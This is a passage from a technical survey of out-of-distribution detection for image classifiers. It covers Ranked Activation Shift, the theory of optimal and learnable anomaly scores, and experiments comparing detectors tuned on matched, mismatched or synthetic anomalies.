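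They also found a more basic problem, which is that SCALE and ASH-S need activations that are never negative. This holds if the network sets negative values to zero, or "rectifies" them, just before the last layer. Then $Q$ is at least as large as $Q_p$, so $r$ is at least 1 and scaling always enlarges the activations. Without rectification, negative values can make $Q$ small or negative, and the ratio $r$ then no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread. For example, with activations (3, 2, −1, −6) and the top two above the threshold, $Q$ is −2 and $Q_p$ is 5, so the factor $e^{r}$ is $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67, and the activations shrink.

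This affects many current classifiers. Of ten high-accuracy ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, eight do not rectify their penultimate activations.

### Ranked Activation Shift

Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), avoids both the ratio and the hyperparameter. It works in three steps.

1. Sort the activations of each ID training image from largest to smallest, and average the sorted lists. The result is a reference profile $\mu_1 \geq \mu_2 \geq \dots$
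2. For a new input, replace its largest activation with $\mu_1$, its second largest with $\mu_2$, and so on, leaving each unit in its place.
3. Compute the energy score from the new activations.

After RAS, every input has the same set of activation values, and only their assignment to units differs. The score therefore depends only on the order of the units by activation. In the three-unit example, this order is the same for the anomaly (0.5, 1.0, 6.0) and the normal input (1.2, 1.3, 1.4), so RAS gives them identical activations and scores and cannot distinguish them. In a real network with hundreds or thousands of units, two inputs are very unlikely to share a complete ordering.

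Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods on eight classifiers. The other methods had hyperparameters tuned on held-out anomalies, which gave them an advantage over RAS. The table shows average AUROC:

| Classifier | Rectified | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Yes | 90.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Yes | 80.2% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |
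| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Yes | 87.5% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 84.0% | 87.2% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | No | 76.8% | 84.3% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | No | 69.4% | 77.9% | 32.6% | 60.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | No | 59.4% | 80.9% | 26.9% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | No | 72.4% | 79.1% | 22.7% | 68.6% | 81.5% |

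On the four networks without rectification, ASH-S always did worse than the plain energy score, and on three of them it was far below chance. SCALE did worse than energy on three of the four. ReAct, which does not use a ratio, did better than energy on all four.

Guglielmo and Masana's claim that RAS beat every compared method in all but one case, ImageNet with a ResNet-50, holds for FPR95 but not for AUROC. By AUROC, RAS also trailed ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200, and ReAct on EfficientNet-B0. Its strength is consistency, since it outperformed plain energy on all eight classifiers, though by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

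Guglielmo and Masana also compared the sorted activations of anomalies with the reference profile. The largest activations of anomalies were higher than those of familiar images on ImageNet, as Sun and colleagues had observed for ReAct, but lower on CIFAR-10. The pattern that motivated ReAct therefore depends on the classifier and the anomalies, which may be why ReAct did slightly worse than plain energy on CIFAR-10.

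An ablation compared full RAS with versions that only lower activations above the profile or only raise those below it. On ImageNet, lowering alone improved average AUROC by 2.0 points, raising alone by 2.2 and both together by 2.9. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone improved it by 1.5 points, but adding raising cut the gain to 0.2. The effect of full RAS on ImageNet varied by OOD dataset, from a gain of 4.8 points on iNaturalist to a loss of 0.8 on SSB-hard, the near-OOD set on which distance-based scores had also done badly.

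## What theory says about detecting unknown anomalies

Every score described so far relies on an assumption about what anomalies look like, such as low logits, distant features or a few very high activations. Statistical theory shows that such an assumption is unavoidable, because each kind of anomaly has its own best possible score.

### The best score against a known kind of anomaly

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of ID inputs and $q(x)$ the density of the anomalies. Suppose a detector must accept 95% of ID inputs and should accept as few anomalies as possible. Accepting an input $x$ contributes $p(x)$ to the first share and $q(x)$ to the second, so the detector should start with the inputs that have the highest ratio of the two:

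$$S^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 states that no other score does better, and the proof is short. Let $A^*$ be the region where $p/q \geq t$, with $t$ chosen so that $A^*$ contains 95% of ID inputs, and let $A$ be any other region containing at least 95%. The difference $p - tq$ is never negative inside $A^*$ and always negative outside it, so

$$\int_{A^*} (p - tq)\,dx \;\geq\; \int_{A} (p - tq)\,dx$$

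$A$ contains at least as many ID inputs as $A^*$, so the inequality can hold only if $A$ also contains at least as many anomalies.

The argument works for any acceptance rate, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this best score is unrelated to the classifier's task or loss. It depends on the unknown distribution of the anomalies, as do the optimal functions for reshaping activations.

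### What tuning to one kind of anomaly gains and costs

Suppose each input is a single number, ID inputs follow the normal distribution $p = N(0,1)$, and the anomalies used for tuning follow $q = N(3,1)$. The best score is $p(x)/q(x) = e^{4.5-3x}$, which falls as $x$ rises, so the best detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs is one-sided and accepts everything up to 1.645. A detector designed without knowing where the anomalies lie might instead be two-sided and accept everything between −1.96 and 1.96, which also covers 95% of ID inputs.

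| | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted anomalies from $N(3,1)$ | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Accepted anomalies from $N(-3,1)$ | More than 99.99% | 14.9% |
| AUROC against $N(3,1)$ | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| AUROC against $N(-3,1)$ | 1.7% | 96.7% |

Tuning lowers the share of accepted anomalies by 6 percentage points if later anomalies resemble the ones used for tuning. If they lie on the other side, the tuned detector accepts nearly all of them. Once more than about 7% of anomalies come from the other side, the two-sided rule accepts fewer overall than the tuned detector. A test on fresh samples from $N(3,1)$ would show the improvement from tuning but not the increase in accepted anomalies on the other side.

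### Scoring by density alone

If the anomaly density $q$ is constant, the ratio $p/q$ ranks inputs in the same order as the ID density $p$. Scoring by $p$ alone is therefore the best choice against anomalies spread uniformly over the input space. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes the equivalent point that the true density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained to tell ID data from uniform noise would.

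Uniform anomalies are sufficient for this result but not necessary. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that it holds whenever $q/p$ is a decreasing function of $p$. In the example above, an equal mixture of $N(3,1)$ and $N(-3,1)$ meets this condition, so the two-sided rule is the best one against that mixture.

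*FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors estimate the ID density and so implicitly assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed. This description fits the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks inputs by their density under a Gaussian, and the nearest-neighbor distance, which is short where training features are dense. Relative Mahalanobis distance makes a different assumption, because subtracting the background distance amounts to dividing by the density of the background Gaussian, which takes the place of $q$.

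Density can fail badly if anomalies gather where ID inputs are most common. In a toy example from *FLatS*, ID density ranks the point 0 as more familiar than the point 1, but the ratio of ID density to anomaly density gives the opposite order. The example's numbers are consistent with ID inputs from $N(0,1)$ and anomalies from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. For these distributions, ID density has an AUROC of 6%.

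A worse estimate of the density can make a better detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treated a generative model of CIFAR-10 as the true ID distribution, so they knew its density exactly. With photographs of celebrities as anomalies, scoring by the true density gave an AUROC of 96%. Scoring by the density of a smaller model, trained briefly on samples from the first model, gave 98%.

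Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) starts from the principle that an invertible change of coordinates loses no information and so should not change which inputs are anomalies. But it does change their density. Replacing every $x$ in the example by its percentile under $N(0,1)$ makes ID inputs uniform between 0 and 1. All inputs then have the same density, so the density score falls to chance. The ratio $p/q$ stays the same because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. A claim that anomalies are uniform is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space, such as pixels or features.

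### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no score beats chance against every anomaly distribution, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the ID distribution $P$. The theorem assumes that different inputs share scores often enough that, with positive probability under $P$, knowing an input's score leaves some uncertainty about which input it is. For any such score, there is a distribution $Q$, different from $P$, against which its AUROC is exactly 50%.

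$Q$ has the same distribution of scores as $P$ but spreads probability differently among inputs with equal scores. At any threshold, the detector therefore accepts the same share of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$. For example, let $P$ be a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and let the score be its density, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Moving every point onto the diagonal while keeping its distance from the origin leaves its score unchanged.

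The theorem only shows that for each score there is some distribution on which it fails. It does not provide a single distribution on which all scores fail. For example, a detector that checks whether the two coordinates are equal would catch all of those diagonal points. The anomalies in the proof are also inputs that $P$ could produce, but in different proportions. A set of ordinary dog photographs with too many spaniels would count as an anomaly distribution, even though its images still belong to a known class.

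### When ID data alone are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect anomalies from ID examples alone. They start with a set of possible pairs of ID and anomaly distributions, and a set of detectors the algorithm may choose from. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error among these detectors as the number of examples grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair in the set and every share $\alpha$ of anomalies among the inputs.

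If any pair is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all available detectors accept the same inputs. The obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. With ID inputs from $N(0,1)$ and anomalies from $N(3,1)$, the threshold with the lowest error is 1.5 if half the inputs are anomalies and about 3.0 if 1% are. An algorithm that sees only ID data gets the same data in both cases, so it cannot choose the right threshold in both. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition:

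$$\min_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are a detector's error rates on ID inputs and anomalies, and $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average. (Strictly, the minima are infima.) In the example, the right side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on anomalies. The left side is 6.7% at $\alpha = 1/2$.

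AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on $\alpha$, but it does not remove the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the theory, derives a similar condition for ranking inputs. The one-dimensional example violates this condition. The best rankings against $N(3,1)$ and $N(-3,1)$ each have an AUROC of 98.3%, but no single ranking averages more than 96.7% over the two, however much ID data is available.

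Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection remains unlearnable even if the algorithm may choose any detector at all and take as many examples as it likes before stopping. Any finite sample is compatible with countless ID distributions, and anomalies could lie in the gaps between the examples. A detector that allows for all of these possibilities has to reject most ID inputs too. Positive results need further assumptions:

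| Assumption | Learnable from ID data? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Fang and colleagues |
| ID inputs and anomalies never overlap | No | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| No overlap, and only finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network | Fang and colleagues |
| Every anomaly is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all possible ID inputs | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| No overlap, and the ID or the anomaly density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |

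The result for finitely many inputs covers detectors that use the softmax or energy score, and Fang and colleagues present it as theoretical support for those methods. Digital images satisfy this finiteness assumption, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible color images of CIFAR size, and the guarantee applies as the training data grow without limit. The algorithm in the theorem can also set the network's weights for detection, which a post-hoc method cannot do.

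The algorithm for distant anomalies is closer to an existing method, the nearest-neighbor detector with $k = 1$. It accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example, so it never accepts an anomaly, and it accepts more of the ID inputs as the training set grows. The number of examples needed has no general upper limit without a known bound on how widely ID inputs are spread. Even with such a bound, the number can grow exponentially with the dimension, because balls of a fixed size must cover the region. The algorithm must also know $\tau$ in advance, which is information about the anomalies.

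This theory is harder to apply to near-OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues suggest that the ID and OOD distributions may really overlap in some near-OOD tasks, in which case their impossibility results would apply. The smoothness condition in the last row allows anomalies to be arbitrarily close to ID inputs, as long as one of the two densities approaches zero near the boundary.

### Natural anomalies and learned features

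One reply to the impossibility results is that nobody chooses natural anomalies to defeat a particular detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves think that the distributions behind common image datasets do not overlap, because they would not expect even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include a house number. If they are right, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero on every house number, and a detector that used this density would catch them all. The three researchers concede that their assumption cannot be tested.

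Without overlap, the remaining difficulty is estimation, and even a small error can make detection fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give an example with a million equally likely ID inputs and 10,000 possible anomalies. If a model moves just 1% of the total probability to the anomalies, each anomaly gets a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each ID input gets $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model assigns every anomaly a higher probability than any ID input, yet its average log-likelihood on ID data is only 0.01 below the best possible. Good performance on ID data therefore doesn't show that a model ranks anomalies correctly.

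They also trained a generative model on pictures of clothing, which had an AUROC of 10% when handwritten digits were the anomalies. Training the same kind of model to also give digits a low likelihood raised the AUROC to 100% and barely changed its fit to clothing. The model could therefore represent a good detector, but ordinary training had not produced one. However, the successful version was trained on the same type of anomaly used to test it.

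Training on labeled images makes a network respond to objects and their parts more than to arbitrary pixel patterns, so distance or density may be more informative in a classifier's feature space than in pixel space. Järve and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, to estimate the density of penultimate features from ResNet-18 classifiers. The density had an AUROC of 86.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 73.1% for the reverse. Density in feature space is thus useful, though 73.1% is below the 79.2% that Yang, Kim and Bahk measured for the much simpler energy score with the same architecture and datasets.

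Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be a change of coordinates that makes the anomalies uniformly distributed, so that density becomes the best score. Finding those coordinates would still require knowing the anomaly distribution $q$.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) avoids $q$ by giving the detector a different goal, which is to find the support of the ID distribution, meaning all inputs with positive density, and reject everything outside it. Its score measures how much of an input's gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights, lies in directions typical of the known classes. The theory's guarantees can certify that an input lies outside the support, but not that it lies inside. This goal suits distributions with clear boundaries. In the earlier example, however, the support of $N(0,1)$ is the whole number line, so a detector that met the goal perfectly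 would accept every anomaly.

Other recent theory starts from neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class shrink toward a single point and the class means become equally far from one another. *MahaVar* (2026) uses this to analyze a score based on how much an input's distances to the class means vary. A fully collapsed familiar input is at distance zero from its own class mean and equally far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. For an anomaly equally far from every class mean, the variation is zero. *MahaVar* notes that training rarely produces perfect collapse. An anomaly could also land next to a class mean even if collapse were perfect.

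Collapse can make anomalies harder to detect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that the compression that helps a network separate known classes also keeps it from detecting simple geometric structures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of feature directions in classifiers trained on a single domain.

Theory gives more definite guidance when examples of both groups are available. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a related problem, predicting which ID inputs the classifier will get wrong. It modifies the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores to compare an input with correctly and incorrectly classified training examples. Labeled ID data include both groups, so one can estimate both densities in the likelihood ratio, whereas for unknown anomalies one can estimate only $p$ from ID data.

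### How much the assumption matters

The theorems establish that the best score depends on the anomalies, but not how much this matters in practice. In the Gaussian example, the size of this effect varies greatly with the distance and the number of dimensions. The table compares the best rule for one known anomaly distribution with a rule that uses only the ID density. Both accept 95% of ID inputs, and all variances are 1.

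| Anomalies | Accepted by the tuned rule | Accepted by the density rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations away, one dimension | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 3 standard deviations away, one dimension | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| 3 standard deviations away, 100 dimensions | 8.8% | About 84% |

Tuning hardly matters for distant anomalies in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, a rule tuned to the anomalies' direction catches most of them, while the density rule misses most of them because it has to allow for random variation in every direction.

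Real post-hoc methods probably have gaps much smaller than the largest of these. The tuned rule in the table uses complete knowledge of $q$, whereas choosing a percentile for ReAct selects one score from a narrow family, which limits both how much tuning can help and how much it can hurt. The size of the effect in a real classifier depends on its features and the anomalies it receives, and measuring it requires tuning on one kind of anomaly and testing on another.

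## Experiments that tune on one kind of anomaly and test on another

One way to measure how much a detector depends on the anomalies used to tune it is to tune it twice, once on a sample of the test anomalies and once on other data, and compare the errors. The classifier, the score and the test images stay the same, so any change in the error comes from the tuning.

### ODIN's own test

Liang and colleagues ran such an experiment in an appendix to their ODIN paper, with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used seven anomaly sets: cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, the scene dataset iSUN, and two kinds of random noise. They split each set into 1,000 images for tuning and 9,000 for testing, chose the temperature $T$ and the pixel change $\varepsilon$ on one tuning set, and measured FPR95 on all seven test sets. The threshold always accepted 95% of ID images, so only $T$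 and $\varepsilon$ depended on the tuning anomalies.

For the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results:

| Test anomalies | MSP | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
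| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

The original table has two columns labeled cropped LSUN. The second must be resized LSUN, because that dataset is otherwise missing. FPR95 was at most 4.5% for every tuning set when the test anomalies were noise.

The six tuning sets agree because they all led to $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, whereas cropped LSUN led to $\varepsilon = 0$, or no pixel change. The temperature was 1,000 in every case. The experiment therefore compares only two detectors, so the agreement between six columns is weaker evidence than it looks.

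Most of ODIN's gain comes from the high temperature. On resized Tiny ImageNet, the temperature alone lowers FPR95 from 40.7% to 14.9%, and the pixel change lowers it by a further 7.4 points. Because the exact temperature hardly matters once it is high, most of the gain remains even when the tuning anomalies are poorly chosen. The effect of the pixel change does depend on the anomalies. It halves FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet but raises it from 8.1% to 13.8% on cropped LSUN.

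The Wide ResNet is a harder case because its tuning sets led to several values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.0014. On resized Tiny ImageNet, MSP had an FPR95 of 45.6%. ODIN had an FPR95 between 25.5% and 27.9% when tuned on six of the sets, and 32.9% when tuned on cropped LSUN. On cropped LSUN, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 35.0% to 21.8% when tuned on the same kind of image, but only to between 28.1% and 31.3% when tuned on any other set, which kept about a quarter to a half of the gain.

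ODIN beat MSP with every tuning set on these photographs, so Liang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of tuning anomalies "appears to be unimportant" is fair for that comparison. It is too strong for the error rate, which can double depending on the choice.

The experiment also left out the cases where the best settings differ most. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 for both kinds of noise and 1,000 for the other main anomaly sets. For a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the best settings for detecting the other 20 were $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$. For the sets of scenes and Tiny ImageNet images, the best settings were $T = 1{,}000$ and an $\varepsilon$ at least ten times as large. Liang and colleagues did not report how well settings chosen for such far-OOD images detect near-OOD ones.

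The best $\varepsilon$ also varies with the training data. *No True State-of-the-Art?*, a 2021 comparison of detectors across datasets, tested ODIN with CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as anomalies. The value that worked best for a network trained on all the data did badly for one trained on less, and vice versa. For users without anomalies to tune on, the paper recommends no principled value and sets $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the settings in the cropped-LSUN column above.

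### OD-test: three datasets instead of two

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, made the separation of tuning and test anomalies the basis of a benchmark, which they called OD-test. It works as follows:

1. Choose an ID dataset and train a classifier on it.
2. Choose a second dataset as the tuning anomalies. Fit all the detector's settings, including the threshold, to separate these anomalies from held-out ID images.
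3. Test the finished detector on ID test images and a third dataset, in equal numbers, and record the share of correct decisions. Guessing gives 50%.
4. Repeat for all compatible combinations of three datasets and average the results.

The OD-test experiments used seven image collections, from handwritten digits to STL-10 photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and two kinds of noise. Six of the collections also served as in-distribution (ID) data. This gave 308 combinations of three datasets, with one for ID data, one for tuning anomalies and one for test anomalies. The conventional test, which takes tuning and test anomalies from the same dataset, had 46 pairs. Testing 34 versions of the detectors on every OD-test combination took 10,472 runs.

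The largest fall was for a binary classifier, a whole network trained to tell ID images from the tuning anomalies. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the anomalies came from a third. Although this network is not a post-hoc detector, it shows that a detector with millions of adjustable weights can learn whatever distinguishes its two training datasets, much of which is useless for recognising a third.

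Shafaei and colleagues found that the conventional test generally overestimated accuracy more for methods with more freedom to fit the tuning anomalies. MSP has only a threshold to fit, ODIN adds two settings, and a linear classifier on the logits has a weight for every class. This suggests that a tuned post-hoc score should lose much less accuracy than the binary classifier did, though the loss may not be negligible.

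On the larger and more realistic images, ODIN did best, and all the methods had average accuracies between 60% and 78%. Comparing an image's pixels with those of its nearest training images worked well for small pictures of digits and clothing, but was close to guessing for larger photographs. Most methods also did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have the same number of images at the same size, so image size was not the only difficulty.

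These accuracies are not directly comparable with the results in ODIN's appendix, because OD-test also fits the threshold on the tuning anomalies. Suppose ID scores follow $N(0,1)$, tuning anomalies score $N(-6,1)$ and test anomalies score $N(-2,1)$. The best threshold for the tuning anomalies is −3, which classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly. When the test anomalies replace the tuning anomalies, accuracy at this threshold falls to 58%, because 84% of the test anomalies score above it. The AUROC is still 92%, and a threshold of −1 would give an accuracy of 84%.

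Even MSP, which has no hyperparameters, can therefore lose accuracy in OD-test. Setting the threshold on ID data alone avoids this problem, so the low accuracies do not measure the harm from poorly chosen hyperparameters.

### A different ranking on medical images

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, applied a similar design to chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and slides of lymph-node tissue. They sorted anomalies into three groups: images unrelated to the task, images taken or prepared incorrectly, and images of diseases missing from the training data. Tuning and test anomalies generally came from different datasets within the same group. For example, with frontal chest X-rays as the in-distribution data, they might tune a detector on side views and test it on X-rays of children.

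The best method on average was a binary classifier, the kind of method that had lost the most in OD-test. Cao and colleagues describe their ranking as "almost opposite" to that of Shafaei and colleagues and attribute the difference to the data and tasks. But the two binary classifiers also differed. Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network on the images, whereas Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the penultimate-layer features of an existing network, which is far less likely to overfit.

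The tuning data were also more varied. For unrelated images, Cao and colleagues tuned on three randomly chosen datasets together, and they suspect that this helped the binary classifier. For frontal chest X-rays, the gap between the four best methods shrank quickly as they added tuning datasets. Shafaei and colleagues likewise advise tuning on the widest available variety of anomalies.

To study near-OOD detection for two chest X-ray classifiers, Cao and colleagues tuned detectors on one unfamiliar condition and tested them on three others. No method did significantly better than guessing across all repeated trials. Poor transfer between conditions probably does not fully explain this result, because images of the unfamiliar conditions were also thoroughly mixed with ID images in a separate network's internal representation.

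### The same detectors with matched and mismatched tuning

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, reported results for both kinds of tuning with the same detectors and test sets. In their "one-vs-one" evaluation, they tuned ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector on a sample of the test anomalies. In their "less-biased" evaluation, adapted from OD-test, they tuned on one of the other anomaly sets. They measured AUROC instead of accuracy, so a badly placed threshold could not affect the results.

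Their own method has nothing to tune when it is used. It replaces the last layer's logits with the cosine of the angle between the features and each class's weight vector, multiplied by a scale $s(x)$ that the network predicts for each image:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{s(x)\cos\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{s(x)\cos\theta_j}}, \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k \cdot h(x)}{\lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

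The detection score is the largest cosine, without the scale. The method requires training the network with the new layer, so it is not post-hoc. It also lowers classification accuracy, from 81.0% to 78.5% for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

The table averages their AUROC results over seven sets of photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. "Matched" means the method was tuned on the same kind of anomaly it was tested on, and "other" is the average result from tuning on different kinds.

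| Classifier | MSP | ODIN, matched | ODIN, other | Mahalanobis, matched | Mahalanobis, other | Scaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 87.2% | 98.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 90.6% | 70.6% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 89.5% | 97.6% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 88.0% | 84.1% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 94.5% |

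(The caption of the detailed "less-biased" table describes its rows as tuning sets. They must be test sets, because the MSP and scaled-cosine values are the same as in the one-vs-one table.)

The Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on all four classifiers when it was tuned and tested on the same kind of anomaly, but it did worse than MSP on both DenseNets when the kinds differed. ODIN was more stable and kept roughly half its lead over MSP on three classifiers. On the fourth, the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it went from 0.8 points ahead of MSP to 2.3 points behind.

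The difference between the two methods is consistent with the pattern in OD-test, since the full Mahalanobis detector fits layer weights and so has more parameters to tune than ODIN. Kamoi and Kobayashi found a drop of similar size for this detector.

Performance depends on the tuning set more than averages show. With house numbers as anomalies and the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 96.5% with matched tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points over five training runs. When it was tuned on other anomalies, it averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 29.7 points over training runs and tuning sets. Some tuning sets must have worked well while others gave results far below chance. ODIN fell from 91.6% to 80.2% in the same test, losing most of its advantage over MSP, which had 77.4%.

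Techapanurak and colleagues attribute the scaled cosine's steady results to its lack of hyperparameters. The method has none to set in use, but they compared versions of its design on resized Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test sets. Such design decisions can matter a lot. In one version, a fixed scale of 128 gave an AUROC of 94.8% for a CIFAR-100 classifier but only 62.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Letting the network predict the scale removed the need to choose it.

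They also found that the cropped images that Liang and colleagues distributed have a black frame two pixels wide. The table uses versions without the frame. Removing it from the Tiny ImageNet patches lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.5% to 88.5% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, so the frame may explain part of ODIN's earlier success on these images.

### Which tuning anomalies are different enough?

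The outcome of a cross-tuning experiment depends on how differently the tuning and test anomalies affect the score, which is hard to judge from the images. If both kinds favor the same settings, tuning on one instead of the other changes nothing, and even a detector that is very sensitive to its settings will look robust.

In ODIN's appendix, patches cropped from LSUN and from Tiny ImageNet are at almost the same statistical distance from CIFAR-100 (0.43 and 0.41). Yet for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on them gave different values of $\varepsilon$, while tuning on random noise gave the same value as tuning on resized photographs. Techapanurak and colleagues found something similar for the Mahalanobis detector on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Gaussian noise was among the best tuning sets for detecting resized Tiny ImageNet photographs. Handwritten digits and printed letters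 were the best for detecting pictures of clothing, and these three kinds of image do look somewhat alike.

An average over all tuning sets can also be too pessimistic, because it includes choices that a user might sensibly avoid, such as tuning a detector for photographs on handwritten digits. But every anomaly in these experiments comes from an existing dataset, and the anomalies met in use may differ from the tuning set in ways that none of those datasets do. Matched and mismatched results are therefore useful reference points, but they do not bound performance in use.

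More recent work often tunes on one set of anomalies and tests on another, but doesn't repeat the experiment with the sets swapped. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, recommends using different anomalies for tuning and testing because anomalies in a clinic are hard to anticipate. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the tuning anomalies supplied with OpenOOD to choose settings for every method. In its ImageNet experiments, the search covered 80 combinations of settings for the new method, 7 values for SCALE and 3 for ReAct. If the tuning anomalies resemble some of the test anomalies, the new method has the most chances to benefit. Because the tuning set is fixed, we can't tell how much of the new method's lead would remain with a different one.

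Matched tuning also remains in use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studies artefacts in medical images, such as ink marks on photographs of skin, and chooses the best settings separately for each type of artefact. This shows the best each method can do, but not how well it would detect an artefact it hasn't been tuned for. The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. With the Mahalanobis score, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers of a ResNet-18, but no easier at some.

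Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Classification accuracy hardly varied, but the nearest-neighbor score's AUROC on house numbers differed by 50 points between the best and worst runs. Logit-based scores varied less. The effect of the tuning anomalies may therefore also differ between networks, which a comparison on a single trained network cannot show.

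Mondal and colleagues ran the most recent direct test. Their results support the same conclusion as the 2019 work and led them to look for a way to tune without being given any anomalies.

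## Experiments that tune without real anomalies

A user who has no example anomalies can make substitutes from random noise or the classifier's training data. The substitutes only have to favor the same hyperparameters as real anomalies would, so they don't need to look like real anomalies.

### Noise images

Sun and colleagues set ReAct's clipping level without real anomalies, using noise images whose pixels were drawn from a normal distribution. The percentile that did best on noise was also the best of the seven they tried on real anomalies. They had reason to expect this, because noise produced the same skewed activations as real anomalies, and ReAct clips those activations.

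Noise is a poor tuning set when it is too easy to detect. If a detector separates noise from photographs perfectly at every setting, every setting scores an AUROC of 100% and the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Adversarial images

A harder substitute is an ID image altered to mislead the classifier. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the correct label $y$:

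$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector twice, once on real anomalies of the same kind as the test anomalies and once on adversarial images. They did this for 18 combinations of network, training data and test anomalies. The table shows AUROC for six of them:

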